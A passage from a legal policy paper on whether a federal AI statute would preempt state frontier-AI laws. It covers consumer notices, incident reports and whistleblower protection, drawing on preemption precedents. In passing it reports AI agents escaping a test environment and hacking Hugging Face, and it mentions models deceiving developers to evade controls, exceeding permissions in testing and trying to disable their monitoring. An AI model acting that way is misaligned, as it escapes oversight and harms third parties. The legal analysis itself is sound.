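The basic part of the transparency report needs little change, except that developers would have to give the facts to buyers, not just post them on a website. The risk summaries are harder to classify. A company buying a scheduling assistant has no use for an estimate of how much the model could help someone make a pathogen. But if it plans to give the assistant access to its network, it would want to know whether the model had exceeded its permissions during testing. That test result could also be evidence of catastrophic risk, so a developer could still argue that the disclosure falls within the field reserved for federal regulation.

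The framework that SB 53 requires fits consumer protection worst. Deceptive-practices law can already serve part of its purpose. If a developer tells customers that it runs a certain test before every release and then skips it, the attorney general can sue over the false claim. The developer can avoid that liability by promising less. SB 53 makes it harder to promise less by listing ten topics that the framework must cover, but most of them concern how the company controls its models, and few customers would consult that information when choosing a service.

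### Chemical right-to-know laws

In the 1980s New Jersey and Pennsylvania made employers disclose the hazardous chemicals they kept. The federal Hazard Communication Standard already governed how manufacturers told their own employees about such chemicals. The federal workplace-safety law at issue in *Gade* required states to get federal approval before regulating a matter such a standard covered. Business groups argued that the standard therefore displaced both state laws completely.

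The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the two states, disagreed. In *New Jersey State Chamber of Commerce v. Hughey*, Judge Gibbons (1985) held that federal law expressly preempted New Jersey's act only where it protected the health and safety of manufacturing employees. The legislature had also wanted to inform residents of the risks they faced and to help fire, police and health officials plan for emergencies, and federal workplace standards could not displace state law on those concerns. The court then examined the act section by section.

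New Jersey required employers to send two surveys, one on environmental hazards and one on workplace hazards, to county health departments and local fire and police departments. Federal law preempted the workplace survey for manufacturers but did not preempt the environmental survey. Gibbons inferred from the state's own lists that if a chemical was on the workplace list but not the environmental one, the state must have listed it because it threatened workers. The workplace survey's primary purpose was therefore workplace safety, and sending copies to other agencies did not change that.

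A year later, the same court considered Pennsylvania's law, which used a single survey of all hazardous substances. The survey was based on eleven existing lists, only one of which came from the federal workplace-safety agency. The trial judge had blocked it for manufacturers because he thought it virtually identical to New Jersey's workplace survey. As Environmental Law Reporter's *Manufacturers Association of Tri-County v. Knepper* (1986) records, the appeals court reversed that part of the ruling. The court reasoned that the survey was not mainly about informing workers, since the listed chemicals could also harm neighbors if they escaped, or firefighters called to the plant.

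Other parts of Pennsylvania's law were preempted. Manufacturers did not have to post the list of hazards at work or follow the state's rules on training employees about them, because the federal standard already governed what employees were told about hazards.

| Duty | Who received the information | Result in manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey's workplace survey | Health, fire and police agencies; anyone who asked | Fell |
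| New Jersey's environmental survey | Environmental, health, fire and police agencies; anyone who asked | Survived |
| Pennsylvania's combined survey | Emergency agencies and members of the public who asked | Survived |
| Pennsylvania's data sheets from suppliers | Every purchaser | Survived |
| Pennsylvania's hazard list posted at work | Employees | Fell |
| Pennsylvania's training on workplace hazards | Employees | Fell |

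The data sheets are the closest parallel to a consumer disclosure. Suppliers had to give every purchaser a sheet describing the chemical and its hazards. The federal standard already required a similar sheet, and Pennsylvania mainly added a registry number for each chemical. The court upheld the requirement because the sheets also helped public-safety officials, and because a supplier that complied with the federal rule had almost complied with the state one.

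These rulings would help a state that wrote its AI law broadly. SB 53's framework resembles New Jersey's workplace survey because a single kind of risk determines the contents of each. A state could instead follow Pennsylvania and require one report on all the ways a model may fail the people who rely on it. The report would cover wrong medical answers and leaked customer data as well as the model's capacity for cyberattacks. A court could not easily find that the report's primary purpose was to address catastrophic risk.

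The court also treated the law's exemptions as evidence of its purpose. Pennsylvania excused businesses with no employees from labeling containers inside the workplace, which suggested that those labels were meant for employees. A judge could examine SB 53's coverage in the same way. The act applies to a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, even if it has no customers, but not to a company with a smaller model and millions of customers. A consumer law would more naturally base its threshold on the number of customers or the kind of service.

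How a state pays for its law would probably matter less. New Jersey funded its program by charging employers, and a trade association argued that this proved the act was about occupational safety. The court disagreed because charging employers was a sensible way to pay for protecting the wider community. New York and Illinois, which charge large frontier developers fees, could give a similar answer if a developer cited those fees.

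The right-to-know cases nevertheless help the states less than their results suggest. The federal standard protected only workers, so state protections for everyone else fell outside its field. A federal statute on frontier AI safety would presumably protect the general public, so California could not save an incident-reporting requirement from preemption merely by showing that it helped firefighters or neighbors. *Gade*, which came later, also considered a state law's direct and substantial effects, which weakens any test based on primary purpose alone. None of the three states with frontier AI laws is in the Third Circuit.

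Congress could also care more about the burden of state rules on AI than it did about their burden in workplace safety. New Jersey's opponents complained about having to follow both federal and state rules, but Gibbons found little sign that Congress had cared about reducing that burden when it passed the workplace-safety law. Developers could point to much better evidence of such concern if Congress passed an AI statute specifically to replace many state rules with one.

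A state disclosure requirement outside the federal field can still be preempted if it undermines a federal disclosure. New Jersey required labels on chemical containers for the benefit of firefighters and the public. In *New Jersey Chamber of Commerce v. Hughey* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1989), the Third Circuit held that the federal workplace standard generally did not preempt these labels. But employers said workers would confuse them with the federal labels, and the court sent that factual dispute back for trial.

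### Berkeley's cell-phone notice

A California city later tried a measure much closer to a consumer warning about a new technology. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has limited radiation from cell phones since 1996. It set the limits about 50 times below the level at which researchers had observed harm in laboratory animals, and assumed in its tests that people would carry phones slightly away from their bodies. Manufacturers had to state the recommended distance in their manuals.

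Berkeley thought few people read the safety instructions in phone manuals, and a survey supported this. In 2015 it required phone retailers to give customers a short notice, on a poster or a handout. The notice warned that carrying a phone in a pocket could expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allowed, and referred them to the manual for safe use. The city said it wanted consumers to make their own choices about exposure. An earlier version also warned of a greater risk to children, but the city removed that sentence after a trial judge held that federal law preempted it.

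CTIA, a wireless industry trade association, asked the courts to block the revised notice while its lawsuit proceeded, but the Ninth Circuit refused. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), Judges Fletcher and Friedland disagreed about whether the notice violated the First Amendment but agreed that the preemption claim would probably fail. CTIA had argued only conflict preemption. Fletcher explained in the majority opinion that the notice pointed customers to safety information the FCC already required, and so "complements and reinforces" federal policy.

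That ruling was preliminary, and Berkeley lost the case the following year. The FCC told the trial court that its website and the manuals gave consumers enough information and that further notices risked "overwarning" them, according to Next TV's *FCC to Berkeley*. In September 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the industry judgment without a trial (*CTIA*, 2020). Judge Edward Chen concluded that the FCC could properly find that the ordinance "overwarns" and interferes with the agency's balancing of federal objectives, Courthouse News reported.

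The Free State Foundation (2020), a free-market policy group, noted that Chen applied *Skidmore* deference, under which a court gives an agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserves. The Supreme Court abolished the stronger *Chevron* deference in 2024, but courts can still apply *Skidmore*. A federal AI agency could therefore make the same argument against a state notice.

Berkeley did almost everything that a consumer defense of an AI law would require. It wrote its notice in plain language for buyers, had them informed at the time of sale, and collected evidence that they lacked the information. Despite its consumer purpose, the notice lost in the final ruling because it conflicted with the FCC's judgment about how much warning people needed. A state AI notice would be safer if it reported a developer's test results without claiming that the product was dangerous, particularly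 if a federal agency had approved the model.

The Ninth Circuit opinion also weakens the idea that consumer protection and safety are separate purposes. The declared aim of Berkeley's notice was consumer choice, but the majority described the city's interest as protecting consumers' health and safety, which was also the FCC's interest. That description helped Berkeley under conflict preemption, but it would have helped CTIA if Congress had reserved the whole subject of cell-phone radiation safety for the federal government.

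A basic AI product notice could still fall outside a federal safety field. A notice telling customers which languages a model supports, or that the seller has replaced it with another version, would be useful even if frontier models posed no catastrophic risk. A warning that the model might help someone build a weapon would be much harder to separate from that field.

### Consumer law in the November 2026 lawsuit

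Consumer law can also apply to AI companies without any disclosure statute. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* named the plaintiffs as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than their current best model.

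The claim rests on consumer law, at least formally. The nonprofits sued under section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. They argue that the companies act unfairly by endangering the public, a theory that does not depend on anyone having been misled. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint invokes California policies on developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorized access. The complaint also cites a state law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

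The plaintiffs say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat from advanced AI. That claim matters because a private plaintiff under section 17200 must have lost money or property. When the nonprofits filed the suit, Meta declined to comment and the other companies had not commented publicly. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after service to respond, so the case had probably not gone beyond its opening papers by early December. No ruling appears to have followed.

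If Congress reserved frontier AI safety for federal regulation, this claim would be highly vulnerable to preemption. Section 17200 applies to all businesses, which would help under *Oneok*, but the plaintiffs are using it to control which models five companies may train. Their complaint also openly relies on a state policy of promoting safe frontier AI, so a judge would not need to look for the safety purpose in a legislative record.

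Florida's case against OpenAI began with a more conventional consumer claim, that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety. Attorney General James Uthmeier filed the suit in June 2026. In September he asked the judge to prevent OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a request still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to users. They sought financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless the company could ensure those models were aligned with human values.

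A court could divide these state cases by remedy. It could order OpenAI to correct a false statement about ChatGPT and pay penalties for it, which would give customers accurate information. But it could refuse to supervise the training of future models, because that would regulate the activity that Congress had reserved.

### Washington's reports on tanker accidents

Confidential incident reports are harder to defend as consumer protection than anything the developer publishes, because published information can change what a customer buys. A confidential report has an effect only if officials act on it. SB 53 requires the emergency office to publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives, but the office must anonymize and aggregate the information, so a customer would not learn which company's model had failed.

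Some reports to government agencies protect consumers. Manufacturers must tell the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission when they learn that a product may have a dangerous defect, so that the commission can seek a recall or warn the public. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to recall an AI model. Sending AI incident reports to a consumer agency with that power would make the law's consumer purpose more credible, though a developer would still object that the aim was safety.

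The Supreme Court dealt with state incident reports in *United States v. Locke*, a case about oil tankers. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989, Washington created an Office of Marine Safety to set standards for the "best achievable protection" from oil spills. The office adopted rules on tanker design, equipment, operation and reporting. A ship that broke the rules could face penalties, restrictions or a ban on entering state waters (U.S. Supreme Court, 2000).

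One rule required ships to report certain accidents, such as groundings and collisions. It covered accidents anywhere in the world if the vessel eventually reached Washington, according to a summary by the shipping insurer Steamship Mutual. This let the state learn about a tanker's record before a spill in Puget Sound.

Intertanko, an association whose members ran more than 2,000 tankers, sued, arguing that Washington had entered an area of federal control in which shipping needed uniform rules. The trial court upheld all of the state's rules, and the Ninth Circuit upheld all but one, on navigation and towing equipment. Thirteen foreign governments had warned that differing rules across the United States would cause confusion. The federal government joined the case on appeal, on the tanker owners' side.

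The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Washington State in March 2000. In an opinion by Justice Anthony Kennedy, the Court struck down the state's rule on accident reports and three others, on crew training, English proficiency and the number of people on watch. The Coast Guard already had regulations on reporting accidents, which Congress had intended to be the "sole source" of a vessel's reporting obligations, according to the syllabus on FindLaw. The Court sent the remaining rules back to the lower courts.

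Washington had pointed to provisions in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 that preserved state power to impose additional requirements. The Court read them narrowly because Congress had placed them in the part of the act on liability and compensation. A state could make a company pay more for an oil spill, but the provisions did not let it regulate how tankers operated.

Washington had a genuine local reason for its reporting rule, since an oil spill would damage its own coast, but federal rules on accident reports still preempted it. A consumer purpose would likewise not prevent preemption if Congress gave a federal agency sole responsibility for collecting reports of frontier AI incidents. A developer could compare SB 53 with Washington's rule, since both require a regulated company to tell a state office about accidents that may have happened outside the state.

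*Locke* and *Hughey* are consistent. New Jersey's environmental reports survived in *Hughey* because the federal workplace standard did not govern what employers told public agencies about environmental hazards. In *Locke*, the Coast Guard's regulations did govern the reporting of marine accidents. The important question for an AI incident report is therefore whether the federal statute has its own rules on reporting the same events.

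The draft Great American AI Act would have set such rules by requiring developers to report incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the draft's definition of an incident left out cases of models deceiving their developers to evade controls, which the state laws include. California could argue that Congress had left those incidents to the states. A developer would answer that, under *Locke*, Congress had decided which incidents companies must report and states could not add to the list.

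California has some grounds for distinguishing *Locke*, because the federal role in shipping dates from 1789 and includes treaties on tankers. Those grounds would matter very little if Congress had explicitly made the federal reports exclusive.

### Notifying the residents affected

A state could replace the report to an agency with a notice to the people affected. All states already require businesses to tell residents when an intruder obtains certain personal information about them, such as their Social Security numbers. These breach-notification laws also apply to AI companies, so a developer whose customer records were stolen would have to notify the customers whose information the law covered.

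Existing breach laws would miss many AI incidents, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face illustrates. According to Athrappully, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's infrastructure. A typical breach law would require Hugging Face, as the business holding the data, to notify people only if the agents had obtained protected personal information. OpenAI would not have to notify Hugging Face's users merely because its agents had carried out the attack.

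California could extend the duty to any business whose automated system gains unauthorized access to a resident's data or accounts. The notice would describe what happened and steps the resident could take, such as changing a password or watching for fraudulent payments. The law would cover a small company's software as well as a frontier model.

To distinguish *Locke*, California could emphasize who receives the notice and why. Washington wanted information about accidents so that it could oversee tankers, a job Congress had given to the Coast Guard. A breach notice gives residents information they need to limit their own losses. Congress could make one federal agency the only recipient of official incident reports without intending to keep victims uninformed. The wider duty would also resemble the fraud laws in *Kansas v. Garcia*, because it would apply to everyone and serve a purpose outside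 the federal scheme.

That answer would become much weaker if the state used SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident as the trigger. The law would single out frontier developers and require them to report the same events as the federal statute, but to different people. A federal agency might also argue, as the FCC did in Berkeley, that the notices would alarm people unnecessarily. Even a successful breach law would cover only harm to identifiable residents. It would not require a developer to disclose that a model had deceived its staff during internal use, or that someone had stolen its model weights, unless the thief had also obtained personal data.

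### Reports for emergency responders

California could instead present incident reporting as part of emergency management. States have long organized evacuations, medical care and other disaster responses, and the Office of Emergency Services already receives SB 53's incident reports. This defense would best fit the duty to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

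A reporting rule designed for responders would be narrower than SB 53. It would apply only when an incident threatened people or essential services in California, such as a hospital network or the electricity grid. The developer would report what had happened, who was in danger and how responders could limit the harm, but would not have to explain its testing policies. The same duty could apply to chemical plants and software companies, so that the rule would not single out frontier AI.

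This design would address part of the problem in *Locke*. Washington asked for reports of accidents anywhere in the world, whether or not they endangered the state. The Court also left Washington free to argue that some of its other rules responded to the particular conditions of Puget Sound. California could say that its rule dealt only with a present danger within its borders and left the prevention of AI accidents to federal regulators. *Hughey* offers some support, because the reporting requirements that survived preemption there helped fire and police departments prepare for emergencies.

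The comparison with local waters is limited because a shallow channel affects one port, while a model that escapes its developer's control could threaten every state at once. The federal shipping law also gave states a defined role in dealing with local conditions, and the AI statute assumed here gives them no such role. A court that defined the federal field as "frontier AI safety" in the broadest sense could also include emergency reports in that field, because they protect the public from dangerous models.

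California would have to persuade the court that responding to an accident is separate from preventing one. Even in nuclear power, where safety is a federal matter, state and local officials protect residents if a plant has an accident. Federal rules require plant operators to be able to alert those officials within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. If a federal AI statute created a similar alert, California would have little need for its own. If it did not, the state could argue that Congress probably did not want to leave responders without an official alert.

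SB 53's ordinary incident report would be difficult to defend on this ground. A developer has 15 days to submit it, by which time any emergency may be over, and a deceptive model may not have caused one. These reports are more useful for finding out why safeguards failed and deciding whether developers need better ones, which is a safety regulator's job.

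## Whistleblower protection as employment law

This section again assumes a federal statute that reserves frontier AI safety to the federal government and exempts no state law. If that statute stopped California from requiring incident reports, state officials could still learn about incidents from people who work at AI companies. States have long limited when employers may fire someone, and the Supreme Court once let a nuclear worker sue under state law even though Congress had reserved nuclear safety to the federal government. Whistleblower protection therefore has a better precedent than consumer notices do. But SB 53's whistleblower chapter is less of an employment law than its place in the Labor Code suggests.

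### What SB 53 gives employees

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about the obstacles to speaking out. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

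California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that section 1102.5 does not cover contractors, or employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

SB 53 partly filled the gap. Under the text published by FindLaw, it protects a "covered employee" of a frontier developer who has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the transparency chapter of SB 53 or that its activities create a catastrophic risk serious and specific enough to endanger the public. The developer may not retaliate against the employee for disclosing this, or use a policy or contract to prevent the disclosure. SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority,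 a supervisor, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not to journalists.

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This could mean a small safety team or a large part of the company. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident includes a theft of model weights that leads only to loss of property, so anyone who works on information security might qualify. The definition in the incident-reporting chapter is narrower. Section 1102.5 still protects other employees who report that a developer has violated SB 53, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

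Legislators removed protection for contractors from the bill before passing it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That matters because AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The threshold for catastrophic risk also limits the protection. An employee who expected a model to kill 49 people would have no claim under the new section unless the developer had also broken the law.

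An employee who sues must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case proceeds and must consider whether the developer's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The judge can also award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. The state's Labor Commissioner can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer that fails to report an incident.

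Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report these dangers and violations internally. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation and show its officers and directors the reports and responses every quarter, except any that accuse them personally.

### The general laws in New York and Illinois

New York left whistleblower protections out of the RAISE Act, while Illinois included them in SB 315. Both states already had general whistleblower laws that go further than California's. Both laws protect people who report a serious danger to the public even if the employer has broken no law, and New York's also covers independent contractors.

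| Law | Who it protects | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Violations of law |
| SB 53's Labor Code chapter | Employees responsible for critical safety risks at frontier developers | Dangers from catastrophic risk, and violations of SB 53 |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and independent contractors in any industry | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
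| Illinois Whistleblower Act, as amended from 2025 | Employees in any industry | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to employees, public health or safety |

Under New York's law, a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough, the Institute for Law & AI notes, and there is no threshold of 50 deaths. A safety researcher employed in New York therefore has broader protection under a law that does not mention AI than a colleague in California has under SB 53. But several of the largest AI companies are headquartered in California, so the narrowest of the three general laws probably covers the most frontier AI employees.

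### Vera English and the uranium stains

Vera English worked from 1972 to 1984 as a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. In February 1984 she told the company and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission that co-workers were not cleaning up radioactive spills. When the company did not fix the problem, she deliberately left a table contaminated with uranium, marked the stains with red tape, and a few days later pointed out to her supervisor that they were still there.

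General Electric stopped work to clean the laboratory, then accused Vera English of knowingly failing to clean up contamination. It moved her to other work and ended her employment in July, when she had not found a job away from nuclear materials. Her lawsuit reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990).

Federal law already barred nuclear employers from retaliating against employees who raised safety complaints. English complained to the Labor Department, and a judge there found that General Electric had broken that law. But the Secretary of Labor dismissed her complaint because she had missed the 30-day filing deadline.

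She then sued for intentional infliction of emotional distress, a state-law claim for extreme and outrageous conduct. She alleged that the company had removed her from the laboratory under guard, called her paranoid, watched her constantly and kept her away from co-workers even at lunch. She sought both compensation and punitive damages.

General Electric argued that the federal ban on retaliation was part of nuclear safety, so Congress had also reserved every state claim about the same conduct. English, supported by the federal government, argued that a state law with a purpose other than safety was always outside the federal field. Justice Blackmun, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected both positions and asked two questions:

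1. Did concern about nuclear safety motivate the state law?
2. Does the law have a "direct and substantial effect" on decisions about radiological safety by people who build or run nuclear facilities?

The claim plainly did not have a safety purpose, because it protects anyone from abuse, whatever the abuse is about. Blackmun left open whether *Pacific Gas* had made motive a binding part of the test. He did not need to decide, because a law with another purpose would still be preempted if its effects brought it into the federal field.

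On the second question, Blackmun accepted that making retaliation more expensive might lead some companies to change their safety policies, but he thought this effect too indirect for federal law to preempt English's claim. He had no doubt that states could apply minimum-wage and child-labor laws to nuclear plants, though those laws also affect how a plant spends its money. The Court had also ruled in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) that a state could allow punitive damages after plutonium escaped from a nuclear facility. Blackmun thought it would be odd for Congress to allow damages that punished unsafe operation itself but forbid English's claim, which sought to punish her employer for how it treated someone who complained.

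He also answered General Electric's argument about the federal whistleblower law. If the nuclear safety field included all the conduct that law covered, he wrote, a state could not prosecute an employer who hired thugs to beat up a whistleblower. He added that the law's "paramount" purpose was to protect employees and that Congress had put the Labor Department, not the nuclear regulator, in charge of it.

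The lower courts had dismissed English's claim under conflict preemption because the federal law denied its remedy to employees who deliberately caused safety violations, generally did not allow punitive damages, and set short deadlines. Blackmun found no sign that Congress had meant any of these limits to abolish state remedies. General Electric warned that employees might skip the federal complaint and sue later under state law, leaving regulators unaware of safety problems. Blackmun called this risk too speculative, partly because most retaliation follows a complaint that regulators have already received.

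### Martin Ventress and the pilot's health

Martin Ventress, a flight engineer, lost a claim similar to English's. He questioned whether a captain had been medically fit to fly in June 2001 and sent two safety reports to federal agencies. He alleged that Japan Airlines responded by making him undergo unnecessary psychiatric evaluations and keeping him from working. He sued under California's section 1102.5 and for constructive termination, a claim that the airline had in effect forced him out.

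In 2010, the Ninth Circuit held that the airline deregulation law, which has an express preemption clause, did not bar these whistleblower claims. But in *Ventress v. Japan Airlines* (2014), Judge Margaret McKeown held for the same court that the Federal Aviation Act did bar them, because Congress had occupied the field of aviation safety. The airline said it had legitimate reasons for its actions, and to decide whether those reasons were genuine, a jury would have had to consider whether Ventress and the captain were medically fit to fly. Federal regulators set detailed medical standards for aircrew and decide who meets them, so McKeown called the claims "little more than backdoor challenges" to the airline's safety decisions.

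The judge limited her ruling, writing that federal law does not preempt every California retaliation claim in aviation, because Congress has not occupied the field of aviation employment law. She also discussed an earlier case in which passengers could sue under state law over airplane stairs because no federal rules governed the stairs. Ventress pointed to a savings clause that preserves other legal remedies, but it did not help him because he had not identified any federal safety standard the airline had violated.

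The two cases differ mainly in what a jury would have to decide. A jury could find that General Electric had treated English outrageously without deciding how clean a nuclear laboratory should be. In Ventress's case, it would be hard to decide whether Japan Airlines had a good reason to ground him without also deciding whether he was fit to fly.

This distinction is imperfect because General Electric also cited safety when it disciplined English for leaving uranium on a table. McKeown did not cite *English*, and a whistleblower could argue that her opinion gives too little weight to that unanimous Supreme Court decision. Federal trial courts in California must still follow *Ventress* where it applies, but it does not bind courts in New York or Illinois.

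### Where a court would have to judge AI safety

Suppose a California developer fires a researcher who told the Attorney General that a model had tried to disable its own monitoring. The company says that her test was badly designed and that it fired her for poor work. A court applying SB 53 would have to decide four questions.

| Issue | Would the court have to judge AI safety? |
|---|---|
| Was she responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents? | Rarely; her job description and daily work would usually settle it |
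| Did she have reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a danger from catastrophic risk? | Yes, at least to decide what a competent researcher could have believed |
| Did her report contribute to her dismissal? | Usually not; the evidence would be emails, timing and testimony |
| Would the company have fired her anyway? | Yes, if its reason is that her test was bad |

She would not have to prove the danger was real. But the jury would probably hear experts disagree about what her test showed, and the company could compare that dispute to the one about Ventress's health.

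The employer's stated reason for a firing can therefore decide whether a claim survives. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. A jury could settle that dispute without taking a view on AI safety. If *Ventress* applied to AI, a developer would have a better chance of getting a claim dismissed if it gave a technical reason for the firing.

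The outcome would also depend on how closely federal law regulated the technical question. McKeown relied on detailed federal rules about aircrew health. If a federal AI statute only required developers to publish their own safety plans, it would contain no comparable standard for a good test, and the researcher could argue that her case was more like the one about airplane stairs. That argument would be weaker if Congress clearly reserved every question about frontier AI safety, including those it chose not to regulate.

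### Three provisions under the two cases

A plain ban on retaliation has the best chance of surviving preemption. New York's section 740 protects nurses and chemical engineers in the same way as AI researchers, so a court would have little reason to think that concern about AI motivated it. Its effect on developers' safety decisions is also about as indirect as the effect in *English*. Individual claims could still fail. Ventress sued under a law that applied to every industry, but he lost because of what his case required a jury to decide.

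A ban on contracts that silence employees is safer still, because a judge usually needs only to read the contract. SB 53 has a similar clause, which bars frontier developers from entering into contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures protected by section 1102.5.

Protection limited to reports of catastrophic risk is more vulnerable to preemption. The California Legislature titled SB 53's Labor Code chapter "Whistleblower Protections: Catastrophic Risks in AI Foundation Models". The bill's findings describe whistleblower protections as a way to increase transparency and don't mention unfair treatment of employees. A judge applying the first question from *English* would probably conclude that concern about AI safety motivated the chapter.

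California's best reply is that the federal law in *English* also protected only people who raised nuclear safety matters, and the Court still described its main purpose as protecting employees. The reply has some force, but the Court was explaining how far a federal law displaced state claims, not classifying a state law. California also directs whistleblower reports to the Attorney General, who enforces the rest of SB 53, whereas Congress did not put the nuclear safety regulator in charge of the federal whistleblower law.

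The chapter has a stronger case when judged by its effects, including under the similar test in *Gade*, because a developer owes damages for punishing an employee, not for releasing a dangerous model. The requirement of reasonable cause is a bigger problem. Under SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk, a court has to consider AI safety in nearly every case where the developer disputes the danger. A plain ban on retaliation would require this only in some cases, such as when an employee reports a technical danger or the employer gives a technical reason for punishing the employee.

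California could reduce the problem of motive by extending section 1102.5 to any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, as New York and Illinois have done in their general laws. This would protect more employees than SB 53 does, without singling out AI developers. The difficulty in *Ventress* would remain, because a jury would still have to decide whether an AI researcher's fear was reasonable.

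*Ventress* is little threat to the required internal channel, because a court can find out whether a company set up the channel, sent monthly updates and informed its directors without forming any view on AI safety. But the duty applies even if the company never punishes anyone. It governs how a developer investigates possible catastrophes and what its directors learn about them, so it resembles a rule on how to run a nuclear plant. A developer could argue that directors who receive warnings every quarter will sometimes delay a release, and that this effect on safety decisions is direct and substantial.

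California would point out that the channel leaves every such decision to the company, but that doesn't make the channel employment law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to accept anonymous employee complaints about accounting, yet it is a law on financial reporting and corporate governance. A channel for every kind of workplace complaint, including unpaid wages and harassment, would be easier to defend as employment law than one only for catastrophic risk.

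### The federal whistleblower bill

Congress may create its own protection for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill was still pending in early November.

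The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not ruled within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not use contracts to make workers waive these rights.

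As introduced, the bill has no clause on state law, so it neither displaces nor expressly preserves state whistleblower remedies. *English* suggests that state claims would survive, because the Court refused to infer preemption merely because a federal remedy existed. The comparison is close, since the CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a line of industry-specific laws that includes the 1978 nuclear statute under which the plaintiff in *English* had complained.

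If Congress passed the bill together with a statute reserving frontier AI safety to the federal government, a developer could repeat General Electric's argument that the federal remedy had become part of the preempted field. The Labor Department's role would again weigh against that argument. Congress could also settle the question with a clause like the one it added to the nuclear whistleblower law in 1992, which states that the law does not affect employees' rights under state law.

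Whistleblower groups worry more about a bargain in which Congress protects AI employees and displaces state AI laws in return. In a December 2025 letter to congressional leaders, the National Whistleblower Center, nine other organizations and Kokotajlo wrote that lawmakers must never trade one for the other (Transparency International U.S., *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). Several of the groups had publicly backed Grassley's bill (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

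The groups argued that preemption would remove three things:

- state AI standards, which define much of what an employee can report;
- protection for reporting violations of those standards, including claims that courts in 47 states recognize when an employer fires someone for reporting a violation of state public policy;
- SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic risks that break no law.

The third objection to the trade is the weakest, because Grassley's bill would also protect reports of dangers that break no law. It would cover contractors and would not have SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths. The other two objections are stronger. Among legal violations, the bill covers only those of federal law, so if Congress displaced state AI standards without replacing them, employees would have fewer violations to report.

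A federal law with its own safety duties would bring some employees' safety reports under whistleblower protection. The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to write risk plans and report safety incidents, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). It does not list whistleblowing among the subjects it preempts. An employee who reported a breach of those duties would be reporting a violation of federal law, which both Grassley's bill and section 1102.5 would cover.

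The groups also warned that whistleblowers would have less reason to risk their careers if no one could act on their reports. This concern applies even if every state whistleblower law survives. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk unless its developer has broken a law. If federal law displaced SB 53's transparency chapter, an employee might still be free to warn the Attorney General about a dangerous model, but the Attorney General would have fewer state laws to enforce against the developer.

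## Safety duties as conditions of selling to the state

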